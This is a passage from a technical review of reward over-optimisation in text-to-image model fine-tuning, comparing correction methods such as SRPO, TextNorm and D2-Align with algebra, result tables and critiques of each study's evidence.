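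Chen and colleagues also have a conflict of interest, because they designed the benchmark, trained the competing generators and proposed the correction method that scores best on it. This matters more for their ranking of methods than for their finding that reward training damaged FLUX, which the fall in GenEval also supports. An independent team could test the ranking by training a model with each method to the same HPSv2.1 score, then measuring diversity with both DivGenBench and DreamSim.

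### Combining gain and damage in one number

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, trained FLUX to write legible text in its images, using an optical character recognition (OCR) program to provide the reward. They found that the model trained with Flow-GRPO learned to make the text large and straight, which the program could read more easily, but the text crowded out other details. Slanted text that a person could read correctly might score only 0.5 out of 1.

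To account for such damage, they used UnifiedReward to rate prompt match, coherence and style, each on a scale of 1 to 5. They averaged the three ratings into u and combined the result with the OCR reward r:

corrected score = r · (u − 3) + 0.2

| Generator | OCR reward | Average rating u | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.584 | 3.43 | 0.449 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.871 | 3.40 | 0.548 |
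| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.954 | 3.29 | 0.481 |

The OCR reward kept rising between steps 160 and 400, but the corrected score fell. People noticed the damage too. In a study, 21 participants saw sets of four images, one from each generator in the table and one from the researchers' own method. For general quality, they preferred FLUX's image 33.1% of the time, step 160's 17.9% and step 400's 8.1%. For text accuracy, they called 82.6% of comparisons a tie, so the higher OCR reward at step 400 brought little visible improvement.

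The corrected score depends heavily on the number 3 in the formula, which the researchers chose because u usually fell between 3 and 4. Step 400 would have ranked first of the three if they had subtracted 2, and last if they had subtracted 3.1. The added 0.2 only moves the curves up. The score can show when a run begins to lose quality as its reward rises, but the score's exact peak and ranking are partly arbitrary, so plotting r and u separately is safer.

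UnifiedReward is also a reward model with its own biases. When the team trained on GenEval instead, its rating for prompt match rose from 3.30 to 3.45 although the images became flat and lost detail. GenEval's prompts specify only objects and their attributes, so the missing detail didn't lower the rating. The team therefore left this rating out of the corrected score for GenEval. They acknowledge that the score follows the trend of reward hacking but doesn't measure it precisely.

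Unlike this formula, cross-reward generalisation doesn't require a choice of weights, but it has the same problem of shared bias. Neither method can detect near-copies, because both score images one at a time.

### Asking people about variety

People can see problems that no existing metric measures, but they need a precise question. Albuquerque and colleagues tested this with sets of images whose variety they knew in advance. When they asked which set was more diverse without naming an attribute, people answered correctly 30% of the time for sets of four images and 27% for sets of eight. Naming the attribute, such as the colour of an apple, raised accuracy to 82.5% for sets of four and 53.3% for sets of eight. Accuracy for sets of eight reached 77.9% when people first counted the variants in each set.

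A useful comparison would show raters sets of images that the base and trained generators made from the same prompts, without revealing which generator made each set. Raters could count the kinds of lighting or the different faces before choosing the more varied set. They should judge quality and prompt match in separate questions, because more attractive images could win a single overall vote despite a loss of variety.

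Human raters can still be biased when the generators' names are hidden. In the leaderboard simulations from the study of attractive faces, the Elo advantage tended to grow with the gap in attractiveness. If training makes faces more attractive, that can raise both the reward and the human votes. Developers can check for this by reporting results separately for prompts with and without people.

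## Correcting the reward by scoring the same image under opposed prompts

An audit can show that a reward model gives glossy pictures a bonus, but it doesn't remove that bonus from the scores used in training. One way to remove it is to score each image under two texts that differ only in the quality the developer wants to control, and use the difference between the scores as the reward. The subtraction cancels any bonus that the image gets under both texts.

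Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), a training method by Shen, Li and colleagues, uses this idea. To make pictures look more natural, a developer can score each image twice, once with "Realistic photo" in front of the prompt and once with "CG Render" (a computer-generated image). The image earns a high reward only if it fits the first text clearly better than the second.

*Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images* (Wang, Chan and Loy, 2022) had already used opposed prompts to assess images. It used CLIP to compare each image with "Good photo." and "Bad photo.", and the pair agreed with human quality ratings much better than "Good photo." did alone. For more abstract opposites, including natural and synthetic, CLIP's choices matched people's about 80% of the time. That may be enough for sorting images, but a generator in training could exploit the remaining errors.

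### What cancels and what survives

Write r(x, c + p) for the score of image x when the control phrase c stands in front of the prompt p. With a wanted phrase c₁ and an unwanted phrase c₂, the reward is

R_diff = r(x, c₁ + p) − r(x, c₂ + p)

As an approximation, split each score into three parts:

r(x, c + p) = b(x) + m(x, p) + w(x, c)

Here b depends only on the image, m measures how well the image matches the prompt, and w measures how well it fits the control phrase. The subtraction leaves

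R_diff = w(x, c₁) − w(x, c₂)

Subtracting the two scores removes the bonus b(x), however large it is. In a CLIP-based reward model, the reward is proportional to I · (T₁ − T₂), so a glossy component that both text embeddings share equally cancels out. A bias tied to the control phrases remains. For example, if the reward model associates blurred backgrounds more with "Realistic photo" than with "CG Render", training will favour blurred backgrounds.

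The subtraction also removes things a developer would want to keep. A malformed hand may lower both scores equally, and then the reward doesn't penalise it. The prompt-matching term m(x, p) cancels too, because both texts contain the same prompt. Real text encoders process the phrase and the prompt together, so some of the prompt's influence remains, but the formula gives no reason to expect much.

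Shen and colleagues also propose a weighted form, modelled on classifier-free guidance, the sampling technique that the guidance scale controls:

R_weighted = (1 − k) · r(x, c₂ + p) + k · r(x, c₁ + p)

Substituting the three parts gives

R_weighted = b(x) + m(x, p) + w(x, c₂) + k · [w(x, c₁) − w(x, c₂)]

Prompt matching and the bonus are both back at full strength. A larger k makes both matter less relative to the control phrases. No choice of weights can keep one and remove the other, because any weighted sum of the two scores multiplies b and m by the same number.

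Suppose the prompt is "a woman reading by a window". The generator makes a glossy picture of the scene, a natural-looking one, and an equally natural picture of an empty room. The scores below are invented.

| Reward | Glossy, right scene | Natural, right scene | Natural, empty room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| With "Realistic photo" | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| With "CG Render" | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
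| Difference | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Weighted form, k = 3 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Adding "Realistic photo" narrows the glossy picture's lead but doesn't reverse it. Taking the difference reverses it, but gives the empty room as high a score as the correct scene. The weighted form ranks the three pictures sensibly, but if the reward model's bonus for gloss were 0.08 larger, the glossy picture's weighted score would rise to 0.37 and it would rank first again. Its difference would stay at −0.01.

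### Training on the early, noisy steps

SRPO also changes which denoising steps can be trained with the reward. ReFL trains only on late steps, because its predictions of the finished image are poor at earlier ones. Late steps mostly refine texture and colour, where many reward-model biases lie.

Shen and colleagues' solution, *Direct-Align*, starts from a finished image x₀ that the generator has already made. The program adds noise ε that it has recorded:

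xₜ = αₜ · x₀ + σₜ · ε

where αₜ and σₜ set the amounts of image and noise. Because the program knows the noise, it could recover the image perfectly by subtracting it, but then the generator would contribute nothing and learn nothing. Direct-Align therefore uses the generator's prediction ε_θ for a small slice of the noise, Δσ, and the recorded noise for the rest:

x̂ = (xₜ − Δσ · ε_θ − (σₜ − Δσ) · ε) / αₜ

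Substituting the first equation into the second shows why this works:

x̂ = x₀ + Δσ · (ε − ε_θ) / αₜ

An error in the prediction affects the picture in proportion to Δσ, and ReFL's one-step prediction corresponds to setting Δσ equal to σₜ. With 95% noise and a Δσ of 0.025, the same prediction error therefore has 1/38 of the effect under Direct-Align that it has under ReFL. In the team's examples, the recovered pictures showed the rough structure of the original when only 5% of the denoising was complete, and were almost indistinguishable from it at 25%.

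The program repeats this at several noise levels for each image and gives late steps less weight. To test whether late steps cause the damage, the team trained on PickScore without the reduced weight, using only the noisiest quarter of the steps, only the cleanest (latest) quarter, or all of them. Annotators compared the three results for 200 prompts and marked the worst image if it looked too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. They marked images from the generator trained on late steps far more often. The test only compares the three schedules, so it doesn't show that early training is free of the problem. Shen and colleagues warn in their code documentation that training on the very noisiest steps distorts the structure of the image.

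SRPO also separates the reward from the penalty. The program removes the generator's predicted slice of noise before scoring the image under the wanted phrase, as in ordinary denoising, but adds that slice before scoring under the unwanted phrase. Because the prediction enters the two images with opposite signs, one score can train the generator towards the wanted look while the other trains it away from the unwanted one. The developer can then apply the penalty most strongly at the steps where over-optimisation tends to appear.

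This makes the cancellation less exact, because the two scores no longer come from the same picture at the same noise level. Some of the shared bonus and some of the prompt-matching signal can return. Shen and colleagues say that SRPO needs no KL penalty, but the developer still has to balance the weights of the two scores.

### Human ratings

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 with SRPO and four other methods. Ten annotators then rated images for 500 prompts, 125 from each of the four categories in a standard benchmark. Five of them rated the images for each prompt, and three experts trained the annotators and resolved disagreements. The last three columns show the percentage of "Excellent" ratings, the highest of four grades.

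| Generator | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align, ordinary reward | 0.294 | 0.668 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

The four methods that trained on the ordinary score all raised HPSv2.1, but all received fewer "Excellent" ratings overall than the base model. SRPO left HPSv2.1 unchanged and received more than five times as many "Excellent" ratings as the base model. From the algebra, we would expect this result if much of the ordinary score's gain came from a bonus that SRPO cancels. A developer who ranked these generators by HPSv2.1 would have placed SRPO joint last.

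SRPO was also cheap to train. It took 5.3 GPU-hours, or about ten minutes on 32 GPUs, compared with 480 GPU-hours for DanceGRPO.

The size of the improvement partly reflects the rating scheme. An image counted as "Excellent" overall only if it was "Excellent" on every dimension, so fixing one common fault could raise many images to an overall "Excellent". The realism guidelines required annotators to mark down oily surfaces, oversaturated colours and unnatural highlights, which are the faults that a preference for "Realistic photo" over "CG Render" should reduce. The study is therefore strong evidence that SRPO removes the artificial finish, but weaker evidence of a general improvement. Another limitation is that the team's own annotators did the rating.

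The ratings do offer some reassurance about prompt-following. To be "Excellent" overall, an image had to match more than 90% of the elements in the prompt and its style. If the annotators followed this rule, about three quarters of the SRPO images rated "Excellent" for realism were also "Excellent" on everything else, compared with about two thirds for FLUX. The GenEval score fell by only 0.013. Prompt-following may have changed little because the generator was already able to follow prompts and was trained for only ten minutes.

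An independent test found a larger cost. Chen and colleagues trained FLUX with SRPO on HPSv2.1 and compared it with the base model.

| Metric | FLUX | After SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.417 | 6.614 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.533 |
| CLIP | 0.315 | 0.302 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.623 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.310 | 0.296 |

Images scored higher on one measure of attractiveness but matched their prompts less well on both CLIP and GenEval, as the cancellation of m(x, p) would predict. When the team added CLIP to the reward, SRPO's GenEval score was 0.659, just below the base model's. The loss was still much smaller than after DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO, and SRPO beat the base model on three of DivGenBench's four measures of variety. Chen and colleagues were testing SRPO as a competitor to their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully than its developers did.

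Tencent, where much of the SRPO team works, has since used the method in a large production model. According to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), Tencent applied SRPO near the end of post-training to reduce oversaturation, incoherent lighting and poor skin texture. SRPO followed supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a version of GRPO, and the report doesn't measure its contribution separately.

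### How much comes from the reward?

The most useful comparison in the human ratings is between Direct-Align with the ordinary reward and the full SRPO method. Raters judged 3.9% of the images from Direct-Align alone "Excellent" overall, a lower share than for FLUX before fine-tuning. Training on early steps therefore didn't produce the improvement by itself, and most of it appeared only after the team changed the reward.

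The opposed phrases don't completely protect a generator if training concentrates on the late steps, which control fine detail. Removing training on early steps from SRPO reduced realism and made oversaturation and visual flaws more common. Giving late steps full weight similarly produced oversaturated and unnatural textures.

The two denoising directions seem less important. A simpler version, which subtracts one score from the other, produced slightly less realistic and detailed images but remained competitive. Shen and colleagues suggest using this version with GRPO, since it needs no gradients from the reward model, but they don't test it. Running DanceGRPO with the ordinary score and then with the difference would show how much of the benefit carries over to a standard algorithm.

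On 200 photographic prompts, annotators clearly preferred the SRPO model's images to the base model's, even though only the base model's prompts had realism-related words added. This suggests that users could not get the same result by typing "realistic photo" themselves.

SRPO also improved realism when the team replaced HPSv2.1 with PickScore or plain CLIP, although CLIP helped less. Opposed phrases can't work for a scorer that ignores text, such as the aesthetic predictor, so the team instead subtracted the score of a slightly noisy copy of the image from the score of the clean one. A preference for a certain palette would appear in both scores and mostly cancel. The example images looked less over-optimised, but the team doesn't report human ratings for this version.

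One variant replaces the generator's own pictures with real photographs, and fewer than 1,500 of them were enough to improve realism further. However, Shen and colleagues note that Direct-Align tends to fit whatever images it trains on, so some of this gain probably comes from imitating the photographs rather than from the reward.

### TextNorm: contrasting the content instead

A year before SRPO, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, used contrasting texts to improve prompt-following. Their method, *TextNorm*, compares the score for the user's prompt p with scores for m alternative prompts p₁, …, pₘ:

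TextNorm(x, p) = exp(r(x, p)/τ) / [exp(r(x, p)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(r(x, pⱼ)/τ)]

The constant τ controls how strongly small differences in score affect the result. A bonus b(x) added to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(b(x)/τ), so it cancels exactly. With only one alternative prompt, TextNorm rises whenever r(x, p) − r(x, p₁) rises, so it would rank images in the same order as SRPO's difference form if both used the same two texts.

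The methods differ in what the texts contrast. For "a photo of two dogs", TextNorm might use "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". The number and kind of animal therefore still affect the reward, while anything the texts share, which can include a requested style, tends to cancel. Kim and colleagues' example alternatives to "Greek statue of a man tripping over a cat" change the people, the cat or the action, but all still describe a Greek statue, so TextNorm would give an image little extra reward for looking like one.

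To test the scores, the team collected 27,500 images for 550 prompts and had three annotators judge whether each image matched its prompt. Plain PickScore separated good matches from bad ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.764. Contrasting prompts written by a language model raised this to 0.780, but random prompts lowered it to 0.641. Adding ImageReward and penalising disagreement between the two reward models raised the area to 0.822, so most of the total gain came from combining reward models rather than from the contrasting prompts.

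Kim and colleagues then used the combined score to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.1. In supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring images, TextNorm won about twice as many human comparisons for prompt-matching as the ordinary reward models, with similar image quality. Under DDPO, the prompt-matching gain was even larger, but image quality fell. The team suspects this is because they tuned TextNorm on labels that mainly reflected prompt-matching. Another possible reason is that any credit for a clean, well-made image cancels out in the formula, so a stronger training algorithm can reduce image quality without lowering the reward.

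SRPO's "Realistic photo" pair has the opposite weakness, since it rewards an image's finish and puts little weight on its content. A developer could add the two rewards, though neither team tried this. The sum would keep both signals, and the image-only bonus would still cancel within each reward.

### Does SRPO just substitute another preference?

The pair "Realistic photo" and "CG Render" itself favours photorealism. If the user asks for a minimalist poster of a white cup in flat colours, a photographic cup fits "Realistic photo" better than the poster does. The difference form gives little weight to the rest of the prompt, so it may reward the photograph. Training could then replace unwanted gloss with photorealism, the same drift that Ban and colleagues saw on cartoon prompts with ordinary preference rewards. Only one of the four prompt categories in the SRPO rating study was photographic,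 but Shen and colleagues don't report the ratings by category, so it is unclear whether this happened.

The substitution is still useful in practice because the developer can see the new preference and change it more easily than HPSv2.1's preference for gloss. Shen and colleagues used other phrases to adjust brightness, or to make the generator's images look more like comics or concept art.

A phrase works only if the reward model responds to it as intended. Of the style words the team tried, "painting" was the most common in HPSv2's training prompts and gave the best results. "Cyberpunk" was much rarer, and training with it produced grid-like flaws and human ratings close to the base model's. Combining a rare term with a common one helped, so the team paired "Renaissance-style" with "oil painting". Phrases also don't transfer perfectly between reward models. The team chose these for HPSv2.1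 and warns that they may work less well with PickScore.

The difference reward may also not fully cancel the biases that earlier audits found. HPSv2.1 favoured attractive faces less strongly with specific captions than with "a photo of a face", so the size of this bias depends partly on the text and might also differ between "Realistic photo" and "CG Render". Developers can check this before training by scoring the same face edits with the difference reward.

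The developer can test the poster problem the same way, by scoring photographic and flat versions of the same subject under prompts that request each style. If the photographic version wins even when the prompt asks for a flat one, the developer could use a different pair of phrases for illustrations, such as "flat illustration" and "3D render". This would require a suitable pair for every broad type of prompt. Chen and colleagues object that choosing words in advance is inefficient and limits the correction to what words can express, so they learn a correction vector instead.

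## Learning a correction inside the reward model's text embedding

Chen and colleagues learn a correction vector and add it to the reward model's text embedding of every prompt. They call the method Directional Decoupling Alignment (D2-Align).

The idea came from an image generated for the prompt "A painting in the style of Minimalism, depicting a baby penguin". The penguin looked oily and heavily rendered. A person would mark it down for having the wrong style, but the reward model gave it a high score. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score, bringing it closer to the human judgment.

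The extra word corrects the reward only if it lowers the glossy penguin's score by more than it lowers a good minimalist penguin's. The good penguin isn't realistic either, so the word would probably lower its score too. The example includes only the glossy penguin, so it doesn't show which score would fall more.

Adding a word shifts the text embedding, so a program can search for a useful shift directly. Shen and colleagues listed a similar idea, learnable tokens, as future work for extending SRPO.

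### Two stages of training

D2-Align starts with two frozen networks, the generator FLUX and the reward model HPSv2.1. Stage 1 trains only a vector b, which has the same dimension as the text embedding.

At each of 3,000 steps, FLUX generates an image from a training prompt. The program adds noise to it and recovers the picture much as in Direct-Align. HPSv2.1 then turns the recovered picture into an image embedding I and the prompt into a text embedding e. The program shifts e in both directions along b and rescales each result to length 1:

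e₊ = (e + b) / ‖e + b‖

e₋ = (e − b) / ‖e − b‖

It combines them into a *guided embedding*, using a scale ω:

ẽ = e₋ + ω · (e₊ − e₋)

Chen and colleagues set ω to 1.5. The guided reward is the cosine between I and ẽ, and the program adjusts b to maximize it.

In stage 2, the program freezes the vector b and trains FLUX for 20 steps, using reward gradients to raise the same guided reward. Users of the finished generator don't need b, because its effect is already in the generator's weights.

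The method takes more compute than the 20 steps alone, because every step in either stage generates a new image and most of that generation happens in stage 1. However, stage 1 updates only one vector, which a developer can reuse in later runs.

### What the vector adds to the score

With ω = 1.5, the guided embedding is 1.5e₊ − 0.5e₋. If b is small, rescaling hardly changes the direction of the shifted embeddings, so

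ẽ ≈ 1.5(e + b) − 0.5(e − b) = e + 2b

For any other scale, b is multiplied by 2ω − 1. If b is perpendicular to e, then ẽ points in exactly the direction of e + 2b, even when b is large.

The formula resembles classifier-free guidance with a negative prompt, except that e₋ is the mirror image of e₊ rather than an independent description of something unwanted. Pushing away from e₋ therefore just adds more of b.

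If e and I both have length 1, the guided reward is approximately

R_guided ≈ (I · e + 2 · I · b) / ‖e + 2b‖

The denominator is the same for every image made from one prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The term I · e is the ordinary score, and 2 · I · b is a bonus that depends only on the image. D2-Align keeps the prompt-matching signal, which SRPO's difference reward largely cancels.

Such a bonus could remove an intrinsic bias. If the text embeddings share a small glossy component a along a direction g, setting b to −(a/2) · g would make 2b cancel it. The vector b could also offset a preference that comes from the image encoder, as long as that preference corresponds to a direction in the image embedding. It couldn't help with flaws that the image encoder doesn't detect.

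### Does stage 1 find a bias?

The program's only goal in stage 1 is to raise the guided scores of FLUX's own images, whereas the word "realistic" was useful because it lowered a score. The program receives no matched pairs of glossy and plain pictures, no human ratings and no measure of variety, so nothing directs it to look for gloss or any other bias.

The formula also predicts where b will go. Starting from a very small b, the average guided reward rises fastest in the direction

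average of [ I − (I · e) · e ]

The expression in brackets is the part of an image's embedding that its prompt doesn't account for. Averaging it over many images leaves what FLUX's images have in common regardless of the prompt. Images with this common look would get the largest bonus. If FLUX's usual finish is slightly glossy, b would reward that amount of gloss instead of removing it.

This interpretation follows from the formulas, but Chen and colleagues neither propose nor test it. The learned vector won't match the predicted direction exactly, because the optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the step size separately for each number in b.

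If the interpretation is right, b mainly restrains the generator by pulling it back towards the base model's average image. The table compares this restraint with a vector that targets gloss, using invented scores for three images generated from a prompt for a flat poster of a cup. The totals leave out the common denominator.

| | Very glossy cup | Cup with FLUX's usual finish | Flat poster |
|---|---|---|---|
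| Ordinary score | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Bonus for FLUX's common look | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Total with that bonus | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Bonus from a vector that targets gloss | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Total with that bonus | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Both vectors stop the very glossy cup from ranking first, but only the vector that targets gloss puts the poster first. The other vector penalises the poster for being unusual.

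The published settings give a rough limit on how strong the bonus could be. AdamW changes each number in b by at most about the learning rate per update, which is 0.000005 if the published value applies to stage 1. Since b starts at zero, none of its numbers could be much larger than 0.015 after 3,000 updates. HPSv2.1's embeddings have 1,024 numbers, so the length of b could reach about 0.48. The guided embedding contains 2b, so the bonus could have almost as much weight as the prompt. The real vector is probably shorter, because different images push it in different directions.

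Longer training might not converge to a small correction. Suppose that FLUX's images have an average cosine of 0.31 with their prompts and 0.5 with the direction of b, and that b is perpendicular to the prompts. The average guided reward would then be highest when 2b is about 1.6 times as long as e, so the common look would outweigh the prompt. The number of steps in stage 1 therefore helps determine how strong the correction is.

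The main evidence against this interpretation is that Chen and colleagues measured more variety in the generator's images than in FLUX's. A pull towards FLUX's average image should leave the generator with no more variety than FLUX, and perhaps less.

### Results for D2-Align and SRPO

Both methods started from FLUX, used HPSv2.1 as the only reward and trained the generator for 20 steps. They also recover images from noise in similar ways, so this is a fairly direct comparison of the two corrections. The last four rows are DivGenBench's measures of variety, within prompts for layout and across prompts for the other three.

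| Measure | FLUX | SRPO | D2-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.310 | 0.296 | 0.343 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.623 | 0.636 |
| CLIP | 0.315 | 0.302 | 0.323 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.533 | 1.771 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.246 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.417 | 6.614 | 6.450 |
| Identity similarity (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.251 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.234 | 0.253 |
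| Layout variety | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| Tonal variety | 0.408 | 0.352 | 0.412 |

D2-Align scored higher than SRPO on every measure except the aesthetic predictor, and higher than FLUX on every measure except GenEval. Its advantage over SRPO on CLIP and GenEval is consistent with the algebra, since D2-Align keeps the ordinary prompt-matching term. But it scored 2.7 percentage points lower than FLUX on GenEval, so the correction didn't fully protect the requested content.

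SRPO narrowed the tonal range, perhaps because it rewards the same photographic look under every prompt. But it also raised style coverage well above FLUX's. Some of D2-Align's gain in variety may therefore come from the short training procedure the two methods share rather than from b.

D2-Align's variety isn't simply the result of a lower reward. When Chen and colleagues trained FLUX with Flow-GRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP together, it matched the HPSv2.1 score (0.343) and GenEval score (0.636) that D2-Align reached with HPSv2.1 alone. But Flow-GRPO's style coverage was only 0.133, its layout variety 0.506 and its tonal variety 0.316. The two runs used different rewards and algorithms, so they don't isolate the effect of b, but they show that models with the same scores can differ greatly in variety.

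Adding CLIP to D2-Align's reward nearly restored its GenEval score, to 0.660, and kept its style coverage at 0.247, but its HPSv2.1 score was only 0.314, just above FLUX's. With the combined reward, SRPO's style coverage fell to 0.198 and its faces became more alike than FLUX's, with an identity similarity of 0.306.

### What the raters preferred

The team also asked 20 people to choose the best of five images for each of 100 prompts. FLUX, DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO, SRPO and D2-Align each produced one of the images, all with the same random seed. The images appeared in random order without the methods' names. An equal split would give each method 20% of the choices.

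| Question | Votes for D2-Align |
|---|---|
| Detail | 61.7% |
| Match with the prompt | 52.2% |
| Colour | 29.0% |
| Overall | 48.2% |

D2-Align won all four questions, and SRPO came second on detail with 16.5%. As in the team's vote on variety, the percentages are shares of first choices, not head-to-head win rates.

The lead was smallest for colour, which is surprising for a method meant to correct glossy and overexposed images. Much of the overall preference may have come from detail. One set of examples, from a run that included CLIP in the reward, uses a prompt for a wooden table in the middle of a room. The team labels the FLUX and SRPO pictures "too simple" and praises D2-Align's for its "rich detail". Many users may like the richer picture, but favouring detail that the prompt doesn't ask for is also an added preference.

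In the vote on variety, D2-Align received 35.2% of the votes for identity, 37.3% for style and 33.7% for tone. SRPO received about 23% for both identity and style. FLUX received 26.7% for tone, so D2-Align's advantage there was fairly small.

### Testing the vector, the scale and the words

Chen and colleagues tested versions of b from different points in stage 1. The benefit became clear and stable after about 2,000 steps. They interpret this as convergence, but it could also mean that b had become long enough to matter. They could separate the effects of direction and length by scaling the vector from step 500 to the length of the final one, then comparing the results of training with each.

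They also varied the scale ω and chose 1.5 because it gave the best results on HPSv2.1 and PickScore. For a small b, changing ω in stage 2 has almost the same effect as rescaling b. Moving from 1.5 to 2, for example, changes the added term from 2b to 3b. The test therefore mostly shows how strong the correction should be. Because they used PickScore to choose ω, it is no longer a fully held-out metric for the final method.

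In the test most relevant to the method's purpose, the team compared the learned vector b with hand-picked words such as "realistic" and with the uncorrected reward. The vector did better than both on every measure used. This is good evidence that b improves D2-Align's own training procedure, but it doesn't show what b encodes, because the words and the vector may differ in strength as well as in direction.

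Three further comparisons would help to explain it:

- Replace b with a random vector of the same length. If that works nearly as well, b may help mainly by weakening the original reward.
- Replace b with the average of I − (I · e) · e, computed directly from FLUX's images. Similar results would support the idea that b rewards FLUX's common look.
- Score matched glossy and flat versions of the same pictures with and without b. A vector that removes a preference for gloss should reduce the gap between them when the prompt doesn't ask for gloss.

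The last test doesn't require training a generator, so a developer could run it before stage 2.

### The same vector inside DanceGRPO

The comparisons with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO are harder to interpret than the one with SRPO. Chen and colleagues trained those two methods for 300 steps, compared with 20 for D2-Align's second stage. A step does not produce the same amount of change in each method. Shen and colleagues found that reward-gradient methods visibly changed FLUX's images within 30 steps, while GRPO needed more than 100. But DanceGRPO also raised the HPSv2.1 score further, to 0.361, which gave it more opportunity to exploit the reward.

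In a fairer test, Chen and colleagues kept DanceGRPO's settings and changed only its reward, replacing the HPSv2.1 score with the guided reward, which used the vector b they had already learned.

| Measure | FLUX | DanceGRPO | DanceGRPO with b |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.319 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.641 |
| CLIP | 0.315 | 0.293 | 0.311 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.677 |
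| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.242 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.417 | 6.068 | 6.353 |
| Identity similarity (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.278 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.205 |
| Layout variety | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.604 |
| Tonal variety | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.437 |

The vector reduced the drop in GenEval from 0.141 to 0.022 and eliminated the loss of variety. Because GRPO only compares images within a group, the vector must have changed the differences between their scores, and therefore the direction of training.

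The correction also removed most of the reward gain. DanceGRPO raised HPSv2.1 by 0.051 without b and by only 0.009 with it, about 18% as much. Some of the lost gain may have been the artificial inflation that the correction was meant to remove. If so, other measures of quality should have improved, but ImageReward and PickScore barely rose above FLUX's scores, and the aesthetic score stayed below it. The team doesn't report human votes for this version. There is good evidence that b protected the generator, but little evidence that 300 steps of corrected training improved it.

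A weaker reward signal could explain part of this pattern. If b only slowed the training, DanceGRPO with b should fall between FLUX and ordinary DanceGRPO on every measure. It does on HPSv2.1, GenEval, CLIP and the aesthetic score, but not on style coverage, layout variety or tonal variety, where it exceeds FLUX. That counts against both a simple slowdown and a simple pull towards FLUX's average image. The gains over FLUX are modest, though, and repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how reliable they are.

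We can't tell whether b offers a better trade-off without comparing it to an ordinary DanceGRPO checkpoint at the same HPSv2.1 score, 0.319, and that comparison is missing. If that checkpoint had similar GenEval and DivGenBench scores, the developer could skip stage 1 and stop training earlier. Early stopping may not be enough, though, since Passaro and colleagues found that most of the loss of variety in their GenEval training came within the first 30 steps.

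D2-Align's own training kept much more of the reward, raising HPSv2.1 by 0.033 and ImageReward by 0.101, so b doesn't always cancel the gain. The result seems to depend on how b interacts with the training method. A developer who adds b to another algorithm should expect to retune its strength, even though Chen and colleagues say the DanceGRPO result needed no complex retuning.

### Where the method can and can't help

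The same vector applies to every prompt, so if it lowers the scores of highly saturated pictures when the user asks for a faded sketch, it will also lower them when the user asks for neon colours. This may be acceptable if the original bias is also the same for every prompt. But in the face audits, HPSv2.1's bias towards attractiveness was weaker with specific captions than with a generic one, so a single correction could be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

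In *Embedding-perturbed Exploration Preference Optimization for Flow Models*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on D2-Align, try to keep the images in each GRPO group distinct. They argue that as the images become more alike, the differences in reward shrink until the algorithm has little left to learn from, which leads to stagnation or reward hacking. Their method, E2PO, perturbs the generator's embeddings within each group. It doesn't change the reward model's embeddings, so it doesn't correct the reward itself.

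In *ReNFT*, Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026) criticise both methods for aiming to prevent collapse during training but not repairing it afterwards. They also object that the methods depend on the reward model's architecture. This objection fits D2-Align better than E2PO, which changes the generator's side. Bao and colleagues didn't run D2-Align in their experiments, so their paper neither confirms nor contradicts its results.

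A serious limit of D2-Align is that its formula requires a reward model that computes a text embedding separately from the image and then compares it with the image embedding. HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIP work this way, although Chen and colleagues report D2-Align only for HPSv2.1, alone or combined with CLIP. The LAION aesthetic predictor ignores text, and ImageReward and HPSv3 have no separate text embedding to add b to.

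A developer could still try to learn a vector at the text input of such a network, but its effect would pass through many layers and could change with both the prompt and the picture, so it would not be the simple bonus 2 · I · b. Correcting one of these reward models may require changing the network itself or combining its score with another score.

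## Changing the reward model or adding a second one

Developers can correct almost any reward model, including ImageReward and HPSv3, by changing the final score, adding another score to it, or retraining the network that produces it.

| Option | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a bias from the score | An audit found one preference, and a program can measure the favoured feature | The generator may learn to fool the measurement |
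| Add a penalty for a known flaw | The reward model overlooks something specific, such as duplicated limbs | The penalty can have biases of its own |
| Combine several reward models | Their biases point in opposite directions | Biases they share remain |
| Retrain or replace the reward model | The bias comes from the training data, and better data exist | The new data can introduce new preferences |

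### Subtracting a bias from the score

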